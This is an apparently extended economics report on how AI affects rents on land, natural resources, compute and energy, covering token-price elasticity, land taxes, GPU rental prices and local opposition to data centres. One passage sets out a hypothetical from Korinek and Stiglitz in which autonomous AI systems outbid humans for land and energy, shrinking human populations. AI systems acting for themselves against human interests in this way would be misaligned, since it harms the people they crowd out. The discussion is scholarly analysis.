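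The evidence for AI is mixed. Companies usually pay for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Rogelberg's *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (2026) reports that the price of a token fell by more than 90 per cent between 2023 and June 2026, while spending on language models doubled in little more than half a year. It also cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that token costs halved during 2025 while use grew by 450 per cent, which implies a bill 2.75 times as large. But models were also becoming more capable, so companies might have bought many more tokens even at the old price.

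Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing providers that sold the same model on the same day. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, which overstates the response of the whole market because it includes customers who switched to a cheaper provider. Such switching can be large. When OpenAI discounted two of its models on the marketplace OpenRouter in the summer of 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other. About three-quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Demirer and colleagues concluded that cheaper tokens do not raise total spending in the short run, but they did not rule out a larger response from firms over several years.

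More recent figures are also inconclusive. American businesses paid 41 per cent less per token in September 2026 than in March, and the heaviest spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Roytburg in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). Yet total AI spending rose 1.65 per cent in October to a new peak, as Ramp's economist Kharazian reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects older estimates of elasticity for cloud computing, which range from about 0.5 to 1.2. Elasticity seems to be somewhere near one, so it is hard to tell whether it is above or below one, which determines whether the rent rises or falls.

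Song's equation covers the resources that go into everything automation makes cheaper, so even a precise figure for tokens would answer only part of the question. If a company spends $1 million more on tokens and $3 million less on programmers, its software takes fewer resources than before, although its AI bill has gone up.

### Income, ownership and access

The equation gives the total rent but not who ends up with the fixed good. Song shows that, once spending on automated goods is settled, each person's share of it is a weighted average:

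share of the fixed good = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the land

Purchasing power here means what people have left after buying automated goods, before counting any income from land. The weight δ is β / (β + γ), or one half if β equals γ. Owning land improves people's access because its rent helps pay for their own use. An owner whose land doubles in value can still afford to live on it, while a tenant with the same salary may have to leave.

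This means that a government can make access less equal by dividing land equally. Suppose Ana, a well-paid tenant, has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and 20 per cent of the land, while Ben, a retired farmer with a small pension, has the reverse. Each person's share of access is the average of the two, so both start at 50 per cent. After the land is divided equally, Ana's share rises to 65 per cent, the average of 80 and 50, and Ben's falls to 35 per cent, because he has lost some of the land that made up for his low income.

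If Ana had begun with 80 per cent of both, the same reform would have reduced her share from 80 per cent to 65. In a simulation of 200 people, Song measured inequality of access by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Equalising land cut the coefficient from 0.235 to 0.117 when the people with high purchasing power also owned the most land. It raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.117 when land holdings had exactly offset the differences in purchasing power.

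The first pattern seems more likely for the sites that rich people will want. Trammell notes that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but most of it is ordinary housing, which the rich have little reason to bid for. A land reform that treated every house like beachfront property could wrongly take from poorer homeowners.

In Song's model, moving $1,000 from a rich family to a poor one raises the price of the fixed good if the poor family would spend more of the money on it than the rich family would, and lowers the price if it would spend less. The poor family gets better access either way, but if the good is housing, other tenants may pay higher rent.

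### Cash, goods or points

A government can help people who lose out by giving them money, goods or a right to use the fixed resource. Money leaves recipients at least as well off, by their own judgement, as goods that cost the government the same, since they could use it to buy those goods. But it doesn't guarantee that they will have a particular amount of any good or of the fixed resource.

Provision in kind guarantees everyone a minimum amount of a good while using as few resources as possible. Song analyses it for the automated good, where the government can pay for more production. In one simulation, it raised the smallest amount that anyone had from 2 to 5, but left people who would have preferred to buy something else less satisfied. The fixed good is harder to hand out, because the government must first get it from whoever owns or uses it now. If the government gives everyone cash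 instead, they still have to bid against each other for a fixed good such as a beach.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each have 50 points for a public beach and cannot sell them, so each gets half of the summer. This is fair in one sense, but it is wasteful if Ana cares three times as much about the beach as Ben does. In Song's model, total satisfaction would then be highest if she got 75 per cent of the summer. Giving more points to people who say they care more would encourage everyone to exaggerate, whereas a market makes people back up such claims with money.

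In Song's simulation, a system of equal points did better than a market unless the correlation between purchasing power and ownership was below about −0.36, meaning that people with less of one tended to have more of the other. The exact threshold comes from invented data and doesn't apply to any real beach.

### What the model leaves out

Song's results all come from algebra and simulations, and the size of the rents depends on several assumptions. The logarithms mean that people's spending on the fixed good is proportional to their other spending. If people could easily replace the good with something else, perhaps a virtual beach, the rent in the second row of the table would still rise, but by less. With an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how readily people swap one good for another) of 2, it would rise from 40 to about 57 instead of 80. With an elasticity of 0.5, for a good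 that people find very hard to replace, it would reach 160.

The model also assumes a single fixed good whose supply never responds to its price. Housing shows how much the assumption about supply matters. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) contrasts Atlanta, where builders meet new demand and keep prices close to the cost of construction, with the San Francisco Bay Area, where heavy regulation limits building and demand pushes prices far above that cost. Much of the apparently fixed supply in San Francisco is the result of local government decisions. If the model included several fixed goods that people need together, such as a site and its water supply, it might not settle on a single set of prices.

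Song assumes competition as well, so automated goods sell for what they cost to make. If a powerful company instead charged 60 for goods that take only 20 of resources, its customers would save nothing, but its shareholders would have 40 more to spend and might spend some of it on land. Rent could then rise as much as under competition, with shareholders rather than customers bidding it up. Song also adds computing power to the model and finds that computing power earns a lasting rent only while a shortage of capacity limits output.

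The model also has no positional effects, so any waste from competition for rank would be in addition to anything in Song's equation.

To test the model, researchers would need data on the resources that go into automated goods in different cities or industries, and on rents for fixed goods in the same places. They would also need something that made automation cheaper in some places for reasons unrelated to land, such as a change in which hardware local firms could use. If rents regularly rose where more resources went into automated goods, with total resources and the supply of land held constant, the central equation would be wrong. A separate experiment could give money to randomly chosen households and record how much of it they spent on the fixed good. To test the result about access, researchers would need records of the same people's income, land and use of the fixed good, because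 separate figures for income inequality and land inequality cannot show whether people with higher incomes also have more land.

### A rising rent is not yet a conflict

When the rent in the example rises from 40 to 80, owners gain at the expense of everyone who has to pay them. Tenants may resent this, but payments can become very unequal without anyone fighting or breaking the rules. A tenant who pays 80 still prefers having the land at that price to going without it, and the owner prefers the money.

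People fight over a resource only when someone expects to do better by taking it than by buying it. Suppose Ben can rent a site for 40 or seize it at a cost of 60, counting weapons, damage and the risk of prison. He will rent it. If the rent rises to 80, seizing the site becomes cheaper, so a higher rent makes force more tempting. But it also gives the owner more reason to pay for guards, or to offer Ben a rent of 55 to avoid a fight. Ben would attack only if something prevented such a deal. He may have no money, the owner may refuse to rent out the site at any price, or the two may not trust each other to keep an agreement that no court can enforce.

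People can also claim part of a rent by voting to tax it. Trammell points out that landlords cannot move their land abroad to avoid the tax, though a tax above the full rent would leave nobody willing to own the land. Owners might resist a tax by lobbying or by force, and their choice depends as much on the country's institutions as on the size of the rent.

Song's model cannot predict any of this, because the people in it can only buy and sell. Song acknowledges that ownership may also bring political influence, or the power to exclude others, even when it earns no rent. A company that owned most of a country's data centres could threaten to cut off its rivals even if computing time were so cheap that the data centres earned no scarcity rent. Those rivals might then want to take control of the data centres, however little they paid to use them.

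## Land and natural resources

Land is the standard example of a fixed resource, and economists still explain its price with a theory that David Ricardo published in 1817. Suppose three plots of equal size yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks of wheat a year for the same amount of work. The first family to arrive takes the best plot. A second family can harvest 80 sacks from the middle plot, so it would pay up to 20 sacks a year to use the best plot instead. When a third family arrives, only the poorest land is left. The best plot now rents for 40 sacks a year and the middle plot for 20, while the poorest earns no rent as long as there is more free land like it. The rent on the best plot has doubled, even though its owner has not improved it.

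Better farming can lower rents. If new seeds double every yield and the families still need 240 sacks, the best plot supplies 200 and part of the middle plot supplies the rest. The middle plot has land to spare, so it earns no rent, and total rent falls from 60 sacks to the 40 earned by the best plot. Song also rejects the claim that AI will always raise land rents, because in his model rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls.

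### Acreage, location and unique places

People use the word "land" for three goods that AI would affect differently. The first is raw acreage, the space for crops, solar panels or factories. Its total is fixed except for a little that engineers reclaim from the sea, but it isn't positional and much of it is cheap. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, according to a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of it. AI could make acreage less valuable by raising crop yields, or more valuable by finding new uses for it.

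Location is the advantage of being near other people and what they provide. Its supply is only partly fixed, because taller buildings put more homes on the same site and faster trains bring more sites within reach. Location can also be positional, as when parents compete for homes near the best schools. Trammell and Patel argue that most of a typical house's value comes from the building or its location, and they expect both to matter less. An ageing house in Kansas City, for example, can't be used to make robots or energy.

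The world's most beautiful beach is in fixed supply, and owning it may also be positional. AI could lower its value only by offering a substitute, such as a convincing virtual beach, and even that would not satisfy a buyer who wants exclusivity. If AI makes the largest fortunes larger, the price of such places could rise long before land in general becomes scarce.

### Why natural resources earn so little

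Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, those countries' share of world income would probably not exceed 5 per cent for a long time. The figure comes from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024), which counts income from fuels and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Eden and Kuruc found that the share was below 5 per cent and had shown no trend for half a century, even though the world's population had doubled. In 2019 it was about 3 per cent.

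Eden and Kuruc use a formula that shows when this could change. If φ is the share of income that goes to natural resources, then

φ / (1 − φ) = constant × (E / G)^ρ

where E is the quantity of natural resources in use and G is the combined quantity of capital and labour. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is zero, the share never changes. If ρ is negative, capital and labour are poor substitutes for resources, and the share rises as resources become relatively scarce.

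Suppose the share starts at 3 per cent, ρ is −1 and the quantity of resources stays the same. If robots multiply capital and labour tenfold, the share rises to about 24 per cent. A hundredfold increase takes it to 76 per cent, and a thousandfold increase to 97 per cent. If ρ were zero, the share would stay at 3 per cent in each case.

Since 1970, capital and labour have grown much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water or timber, and natural resources' share of income has stayed flat. This suggests ρ has been close to zero. But Eden and Kuruc were asking about human populations near their past size, so their evidence is much weaker for an economy with a thousand times as many machines. Trammell and Patel think the share will "presumably rise to 100%" if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though it may stay low for a long time before that.

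How long solar energy can support growth depends on how fast the economy grows. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017), people use about 0.1 per cent of the energy that Earth receives from the sun, so energy use could grow roughly a thousandfold. If it grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take more than 230 years to reach that limit. At 30 per cent a year it would take 26 years, and if energy use doubled every year, it would take 10. Land would become scarce well before then, since solar panels cannot cover every field and town.

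### The evidence that land gains early

Others expect landowners to gain much sooner. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* recounts that in 1868 the journalist Henry George predicted the railway would make San Francisco a great commercial city, but that most of the profits would go to landowners while tenants got only higher rents. By 1879 he had turned this into a general explanation of why poverty persisted in the most advanced cities. Fair Observer draws a broader lesson from George, that productivity gains go to whatever is scarce, and that what is scarce can change. *The Ultimate Scarcity*, a self-published essay, applies his argument to advanced AI and predicts that buildings will become cheap and land expensive.

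House prices support part of this argument. Knoll, Schularick and Steger, in *No Price Like Home*, collected prices for 14 advanced economies since 1870. Between 1950 and 2012, after adjusting for inflation, the average house price rose 3.3-fold. Construction costs rose only 1.5-fold, while the price of residential land rose 7.5-fold. If land makes up half the value of a house, its part in the increase is

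0.5 × log(7.5) / log(3.3) = 0.84

or 84 per cent. Assuming that land makes up a quarter or three-quarters of the value instead gives a range of 76 to 92 per cent. The researchers had to infer most of the land prices from house prices and construction costs, but their estimates closely matched recorded land prices in the four countries where they could compare them.

Housing also accounts for a long-run rise in the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, finds that, after allowing for wear and tear, housing's part of that share in the G7 economies rose from about 3 per cent of income to 9 per cent between 1948 and 2010, while the part from all other private capital fell from 23 per cent to 20. Rognlie attributes housing's rise to scarcer land and more expensive building, which reduced the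 amount of housing but raised rents by more than enough to make up for it. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, likewise argues that much of the growth in wealth has come from land and other sources of rent, rather than from machines and other produced capital.

These findings are consistent with the 5 per cent figure, because Eden and Kuruc left out the land under cities. Trammell and Patel say in a footnote that the share is much higher with urban land included. The evidence on houses is therefore mainly about location. Farmland prices have risen too, more than doubling in real terms since 1900 in the 11 countries for which Knoll and colleagues had data, but incomes have risen much more.

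Growth does not always make location more expensive. From the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, real house prices hardly rose, even though populations and incomes did. Miles and Sefton (2021), in *House Prices and Growth with Fixed Land Supply*, attribute this to faster travel. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour can reach about 80 square kilometres within an hour. On a tram averaging 20 kilometres an hour, they can reach about 1,250 square kilometres, 16 times as much. Miles and Sefton calculate how fast travel has to improve to keep land and house prices flat, and find that many countries met this condition for about a century before improvements in travel slowed.

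Whether AI makes location more or less valuable depends on why people want to live near each other. Trammell and Patel point out that a factory run by robots doesn't need to be near skilled workers, so it could go almost anywhere. People who no longer have jobs wouldn't need to live near work. But they would still want to be near friends, and with more money and free time they might pay more for a lively neighbourhood. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine rich owners taking the homes near a city's centre while workers move to the edge and spend longer commuting. This outcome seems more likely under partial automation, when many people still have jobs to travel to.

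Competition for location already affects politics, even when land is plentiful outside big cities. High housing costs have become an important election issue and have helped fuel populism around the world, according to Naked Capitalism's *House Prices in Big Cities Cannot Be Expected to Come Down Any Time Soon* (2025).

### How machines could outbid workers for land

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how a fixed resource could make workers poorer while the economy grows. In their model, machines can do everything that human workers do, so an extra machine raises output but also makes labour more plentiful, which lowers wages. Existing workers lose exactly what the owners of capital and land gain from cheaper labour, so this transfer is constant-sum even though total output rises. Wages can recover if investors can build more of everything that workers use. But investors cannot build more land,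 so if workers use land, wages eventually fall and landowners collect the gains.

To see how this happens, suppose a robot can farm any of the three plots for 10 sacks a year in energy and parts. At first, a worker who loses a job on the best plot can move to free land as poor as the third plot and still harvest 60 sacks. But robot owners can net 50 sacks a year from each plot of that land, so they soon claim all of it. After that, no landowner will pay a worker more than 10 sacks a year, because a robot does the same work at that price.

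| Plot | Harvest | Rent with human farmers | Rent with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| **Middle** | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| **Poorest** | 60 | 0 | 50 |

The harvest is still 240 sacks, but total rent has risen from 60 to 210. A person who needs 30 sacks a year to live can no longer earn that much by farming, while someone who owns even the poorest plot receives 50 sacks in rent without working. Shares in the robots' manufacturer might also help, but only if the company made a profit.

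Korinek and Stiglitz then consider a more distant possibility, which they concede requires some "suspension of disbelief", in which AI systems act for themselves and humans cannot own them. They compare it to Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory that scarce resources limit how many people can survive. AI systems would need energy and materials to maintain and copy themselves, just as people need food and housing. The cost of computing has fallen quickly for decades, while the cost of raising a child changes slowly.

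AI systems' purchases of resources might do people little harm at first, because the systems would mostly buy materials such as silicon, which few people want for themselves, and people would gain from the trade. As the systems multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy until many people could no longer afford much of either. The human population could then shrink even if nobody starved, because couples might decide that they could not give a child enough space, education or prospects.

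Some of this would depend on who owned the resources. People own the land to begin with, so a higher price would not force them off it. Many would still choose to sell to AI systems, which might be more patient than people and able to earn more from the same land. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding such sales, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Unlike land, energy is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rose with its price.

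A ban on sales would also prevent deals that both sides wanted. The best argument for a ban is that a sale can harm people who have no say in it, such as the seller's grandchildren. A ban would not help people who owned no land to begin with, and it would work only if AI systems obeyed property law, an assumption that Korinek and Stiglitz state in a footnote.

### Density, the sea and space

Higher crop yields, more efficient solar panels and other improvements that save land could delay the effects of land scarcity. When land is the main limit on growth, researchers have more reason to look for such improvements, and Korinek and Stiglitz show that long-run growth may then depend on how quickly researchers find them.

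Cities could fit more people onto the same land. If robots made tall buildings cheap, the remaining obstacles would be people's tastes and the law. Miles warns that house prices are more likely to keep rising if people become less willing to live high up or underground. A passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Land Rather than Capital the Long-Run Oppressor of the Workers* says that Paris severely restricts building heights, which preserves the city's appearance but keeps out many people who would like to live there. Faster transport could help without changing the skyline. In Imperial College London's *What is the one thing that would make the biggest impact on the housing crisis?*, Miles says that future house prices could be very different if transport improved as quickly as it did between 1850 and 1950.

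Trammell and Patel think new technologies may allow large amounts of capital to operate in the sea and outer space. Space would also provide much more energy, though the supply within reach would still be limited. In the three-plot example, the added room would be like newly discovered free land. If this land were as good as the poorest plot and robots' owners could not claim all of it, rents on the existing plots would fall back towards 40, 20 and 0.

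None of this would produce a second copy of the most beautiful beach, and a solar farm in orbit can't replace a home near one's friends. Expansion also doesn't undo early claims. The first family in Ricardo's example keeps the best plot, however much land later families discover. If only a few companies or governments can reach space at first, they could take the most useful sites there before anyone else arrives. Most people would then have a smaller share of all land, even though the total had grown.

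### What a land tax can do

George's followers want governments to collect land rent through taxes. Most taxes discourage the activity they tax, but a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that such a tax could make everyone better off from automation, because the government could compensate workers for their losses without discouraging production. In the robot version of the three-plot example, a tax of 150 sacks would give each of the three farming families 50 sacks on top of the 10 each could earn, and still leave the landowners with the 60 they had before.

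Land taxes are harder to design in practice. The price of a farm includes the value of its irrigation system, and a tax on the whole price would discourage farmers from building one. Developers can also raise the value of the land around them, and Supply-Side Liberal's *The Wrong Side of Cobb-Douglas* recommends letting them keep some of that increase.

Some Georgists already want to apply land value tax to AI. In May 2026, a senior South Korean policymaker suggested paying citizens a dividend from the extra tax revenue from companies profiting from the AI boom, such as Samsung. In *What Would Henry George Say?*, Dziedzicki (2026) proposed adding a land value tax to this plan, especially on the sites of factories that make AI equipment.

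Trammell and Patel favour taxing natural resources more than other capital, but they argue that this cannot cap inequality by itself. The tax can raise only what the resources earn, so if they earn 5 per cent of all income, it cannot redistribute the other 95 per cent. They suggest that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to 0.95. The highest recorded figure is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If that 5 per cent were as concentrated as other income, taxing all of it and dividing the proceeds equally would lower the coefficient only to about 0.90. The resources would have to earn about a third of all income for the same policy to lower it to 0.63.

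The tax could still help poor people a great deal. If average income rose a hundredfold, dividing 5 per cent of total income equally would give each person five times today's average income. That would buy plenty of what machines could produce, but it would not help anyone outbid much richer people for beachfront houses.

To limit inequality itself, Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, including machines and company shares. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue once people earn little from work, and taxes on capital to take over if AI systems come to dominate the economy. But capital, unlike land, can move. An investor can build the next robot factory in a country with a lower tax, so governments would have to agree on a common rate. Putting factories at sea or in space would ease the shortage of land, but it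 could make them harder to tax by placing them outside any country's jurisdiction.

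## Compute and energy: scarce now, expandable later

A robot factory in a desert or out at sea would still need chips and electricity. Unlike land, both can be produced, so a shortage should end once investors have had time to build more capacity. But in March 2026, companies could find hardly any AI chips to rent for any contract length, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

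### Copying a model and running it

Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing, but running each copy requires chips. The chips have to hold the weights in memory and do billions of calculations for every token they produce. They can serve many users at once, but each user takes up some of their memory and time. When the chips are at capacity, the next user has to wait or pay for more chips.

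This cost is easy to see with open-weight models because anyone can download them for free. Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that running such models on rented hardware costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens. At a rent of $3 an hour, a chip would have to produce about 9 million tokens an hour to bring the cost down to $0.35, and 25 million to bring it down to $0.12. Both costs assume that the chip is always busy. If it stood idle half the time, each token would cost twice as much.

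Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. According to SemiAnalysis, a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering one chip for an hour would cost about 21 cents, while chips of the same generation rented for more than $6 an hour in December 2026. But chips can't run without power, so a missing grid connection can delay a data centre even if its owner can easily afford the electricity.

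### Where the shortages are

A data centre needs a building, power, memory, processors and money, and whichever is scarcest limits the rest. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026), the industry had too few data centres to put chips in in 2025. By early 2026 it had more data centres but too few chips, and by the middle of the year financing had become one of the main obstacles.

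A shortage of one component, such as memory, can hold back everything else. When memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. The most advanced processors come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, whose newest production lines were already short of capacity. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, so higher prices bring little extra output at first.

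For electricity, the clearest sign of strain is a 9.3-fold rise in the price that PJM, the grid operator for an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. SemiAnalysis blamed the rise on the design of PJM's market. The table lists these signs alongside typical building times, which vary a lot between projects.

| Part of the supply chain | Price or capacity | Typical time to add more |
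|---|---|---|
| **Power stations and grid connections** | PJM's capacity price up 9.3-fold | Several years |
| **Data-centre buildings** | Main shortage in 2025, eased by early 2026 | One to three years |
| **Memory** | Contract prices in early 2026 heading for four to five times the year before | Two years or more for a new factory |
| **Advanced processors** | TSMC's newest lines short of capacity | Three years or more for a new factory |
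| **Chips ready to rent** | By April 2026, customers had booked everything due to open before about September | A few months, if servers and space are available |
| **Finance** | By July 2026, some rental companies wanted the whole contract paid in advance | Depends on lenders |

### Rents that end and rents that last

Suppose a new chip costs $2 an hour to buy, house and run, including an ordinary profit. If a shortage lets its owner charge $3, the extra $1 is a scarcity rent. This rent gives other investors a reason to add chips, and if their chips arrive after three years, the price returns to $2. By then the owner has collected about $26,000 in rent. The rent would last longer if something kept new chips out, such as a ban on data centres or a single supplier that limited output to keep prices high.

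Rent can also disappear without anyone building another chip. In one of Song's simulations, people want 100 units of an automated good, which producers make from 10 units of compute (computing power) and some other resources:

X = A × K^0.35 × R^0.65

Here X is output, K is compute, R is other resources and A is productivity. Under competition, the owners of compute receive 35 per cent of what customers pay. As A rises, producers can make the same 100 units with less of the other resources, and each tenfold rise divides the total customers pay by about 35. In the simulation, productivity rises about 50,000-fold and the rent on compute falls from 64.28 to 0.000004, although the owners' share stays at 35 per cent.

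In another of Song's simulations, the available compute can produce only a fixed amount, however good the technology gets. Customers want more than that, so they bid up the price. At first they pay about 546 in total, of which 100 covers production costs and 445.50 is rent. Better technology then cuts production costs almost to zero, but no competitor can add output and undercut the price, so the owners of compute keep the 100. The resources freed from production also give people more of other goods, which makes them willing to pay about 61 more for the automated good. Together, these changes raise the rent to 606.53.

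Once the rent on compute has vanished, owning compute does not improve a family's access to a fixed good such as a beach house. At the end of the throughput simulation, however, each extra percentage point in a family's share of compute raises its share of the fixed good by about 0.3 points.

Real chips are more like the throughput case during a shortage, when customers want more than the chips can produce. The shortage ends when factories catch up, or when better software gets enough out of existing chips to meet demand. Software can end it only by improving faster than demand grows.

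### Has demand for computing stopped running out?

For decades, computing got cheaper so quickly that nobody could earn a lasting rent on an old chip. Moore's law describes the industry's long record of fitting more computing power onto chips. On Patel's podcast, Trammell offered a "pessimistic framing" of it, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months. People were finding new uses for computation, but not fast enough to keep up its price. Patel added that the share of the economy spent on computing had been falling, a result he credited to the economist Chad Jones.

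Patel thought AI might have ended this pattern. As evidence, he said an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available.

Contract prices do not support the claim. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts H100 contracts at $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, and SemiAnalysis puts them at $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026. Prices rose again later in 2026, but the size of the rise depends heavily on the measure. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median of $3.53 for advertised offers, compared with $2.74 for transactions. Comparing advertised offers with 2023 contracts could therefore show an increase that buyers were not paying.

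Patel's broader point is stronger. If the value of computation had halved every 18 months, an H100 hour that cost $3 in 2023 would have cost 75 cents in 2026. Instead, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, when many people expected newer chips to make the H100 almost worthless, but it rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery to image and video generation and, above all, to AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. It argues that rents could go much higher if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in this market, but it bases the price series on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

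By the end of 2026 the evidence was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply in November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on chip rentals, SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Yet average rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose over the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92 by Ornn's measure and from $5.52 to $6.62 by SemiAnalysis's, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. SpaceX's new price was still above both averages, so the cut may have corrected an unusually high price rather than started a general fall.

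New export rules had also forced rental companies to drop Chinese customers. The head of one such company estimated that this might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, or roughly 480,000 GB300 chips, but did not expect a glut.

Meanwhile, token prices kept falling. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. AI companies were therefore paying more for chips while getting less for each token. They can accept lower profits or borrow for a while, but if this continues, they will have to raise their prices, get more tokens from each chip or rent fewer chips. Chip rents have risen since late 2025, but not for long enough to show that computing has departed from its old pattern.

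### When growth follows compute

Compute would matter far more if machines did all the work that growth depends on. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Suppose growth requires both energy, which machines produce, and deliveries, which people make. As machines multiply, the supply of energy grows but the number of deliveries doesn't, so each delivery becomes more valuable. Eventually it is worth using compute for deliveries too. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, until machines do some of the work in all of them.

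In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is then

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. If A is 1 and H is 50, more compute has the following effect.

| Compute | Output | Paid to workers | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 | 4.8% |
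| 10,000 | 10,050 | 50 | 0.5% |

The first tenfold increase in compute raises output sevenfold. The next raises it 9.6-fold, and after that output and compute grow at nearly the same rate. Workers' pay does not fall, because each worker still saves the compute needed to replace them. But almost all the new income goes to the owners of compute, so workers' share of income approaches zero even though the growth is positive-sum.

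Restrepo puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and estimates that a human brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18. Together, the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match the brains of the world's more than eight billion people, computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Better algorithms could bring the date forward, since a program may need far less computation than a brain does for the same job.

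Restrepo assumes that Q grows but does not explain where the additional compute comes from. For physical work, Q also has to include energy. The expansion of chips and power therefore sets the pace of economic growth in the model, but the model does not predict how fast they will expand. Restrepo also extends the argument to research. AI scientists could keep technology improving even with a shrinking population, but the pace would depend on the growth of compute, without the runaway explosion that some people expect.

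### Enough chips, or more than a rival?

A company that needs chips to serve its customers can stop buying when it has enough, and some seem to have reached that point. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said in December 2026 that startups that had committed to too many servers were quietly looking for others to use them.

A company that wants more chips than its rival may never have enough. If two AI developers with 100,000 chips each both double their stock, they can serve more users, but neither has more chips than the other. A government that wanted more compute than another country for military advantage would have the same problem.

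During a shortage, it is hard to tell why companies are securing chips. In early 2026, customers with chips on flexible terms refused to give them up, and large AI developers renewed contracts for old chips while reserving huge numbers of new ones for four or five years. These buyers may have needed all the chips, or wanted to keep them from competitors. They may also have feared that they couldn't get more later, and buying early for that reason makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

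When chips are plentiful, it is easier to tell why a developer wanted them. One that feared a shortage can give some up, while one that wants a lead will keep its chips for as long as its rivals keep theirs. Parekh reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX in late 2026. This seems more consistent with wanting enough chips than with wanting the most, although Anthropic may have found cheaper ones elsewhere.

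### Who pays for a data centre?

People who live near a data centre have to put up with the building, even though its users can live anywhere. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres. They sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

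A data centre's neighbours breathe the exhaust from its generators and may share its water supply, but higher electricity prices can affect every household on the same grid. Until someone builds more power stations, a new data centre competes with those households for the existing supply. If this raises the price, the owners of power stations gain what other customers lose. That transfer is constant-sum, even if the data centre is worth far more than it costs.

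Compensation could let both the owner and local people gain from such a project. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $50 million a year and cost local people the equivalent of $20 million a year. If the owner pays them $30 million a year, they are $10 million better off and the owner still makes $20 million. If the data centre would instead cost them $60 million a year, the owner could not afford to compensate them fully, and the town would be right to refuse.

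People voting on a ban cannot say what payment they would accept. Even if the company and the town council agree on a payment, it may not reach households elsewhere on the grid. Residents may also doubt that the company will keep to its promised limit on water once the building is up and they have lost their bargaining power. The company could answer some of these objections by paying for its own power supply and putting money in a fund that residents can claim if the company breaks the agreement. That would not satisfy people who object to AI itself or who would not accept money for a damaged aquifer.

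Residents had little reason to count the benefits to users elsewhere, so their votes do not prove that the projects would have done more harm than good overall. The companies also had little reason to count the costs to neighbours. A ban in one town mostly sends the builder to another, but if enough towns refuse, the law fixes the supply of sites, much as it fixes the supply of homes in San Francisco. The owners of existing data centres can then collect a lasting rent. Phillips already expects this kind of opposition to make AI more expensive to provide.

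### How far energy use could grow

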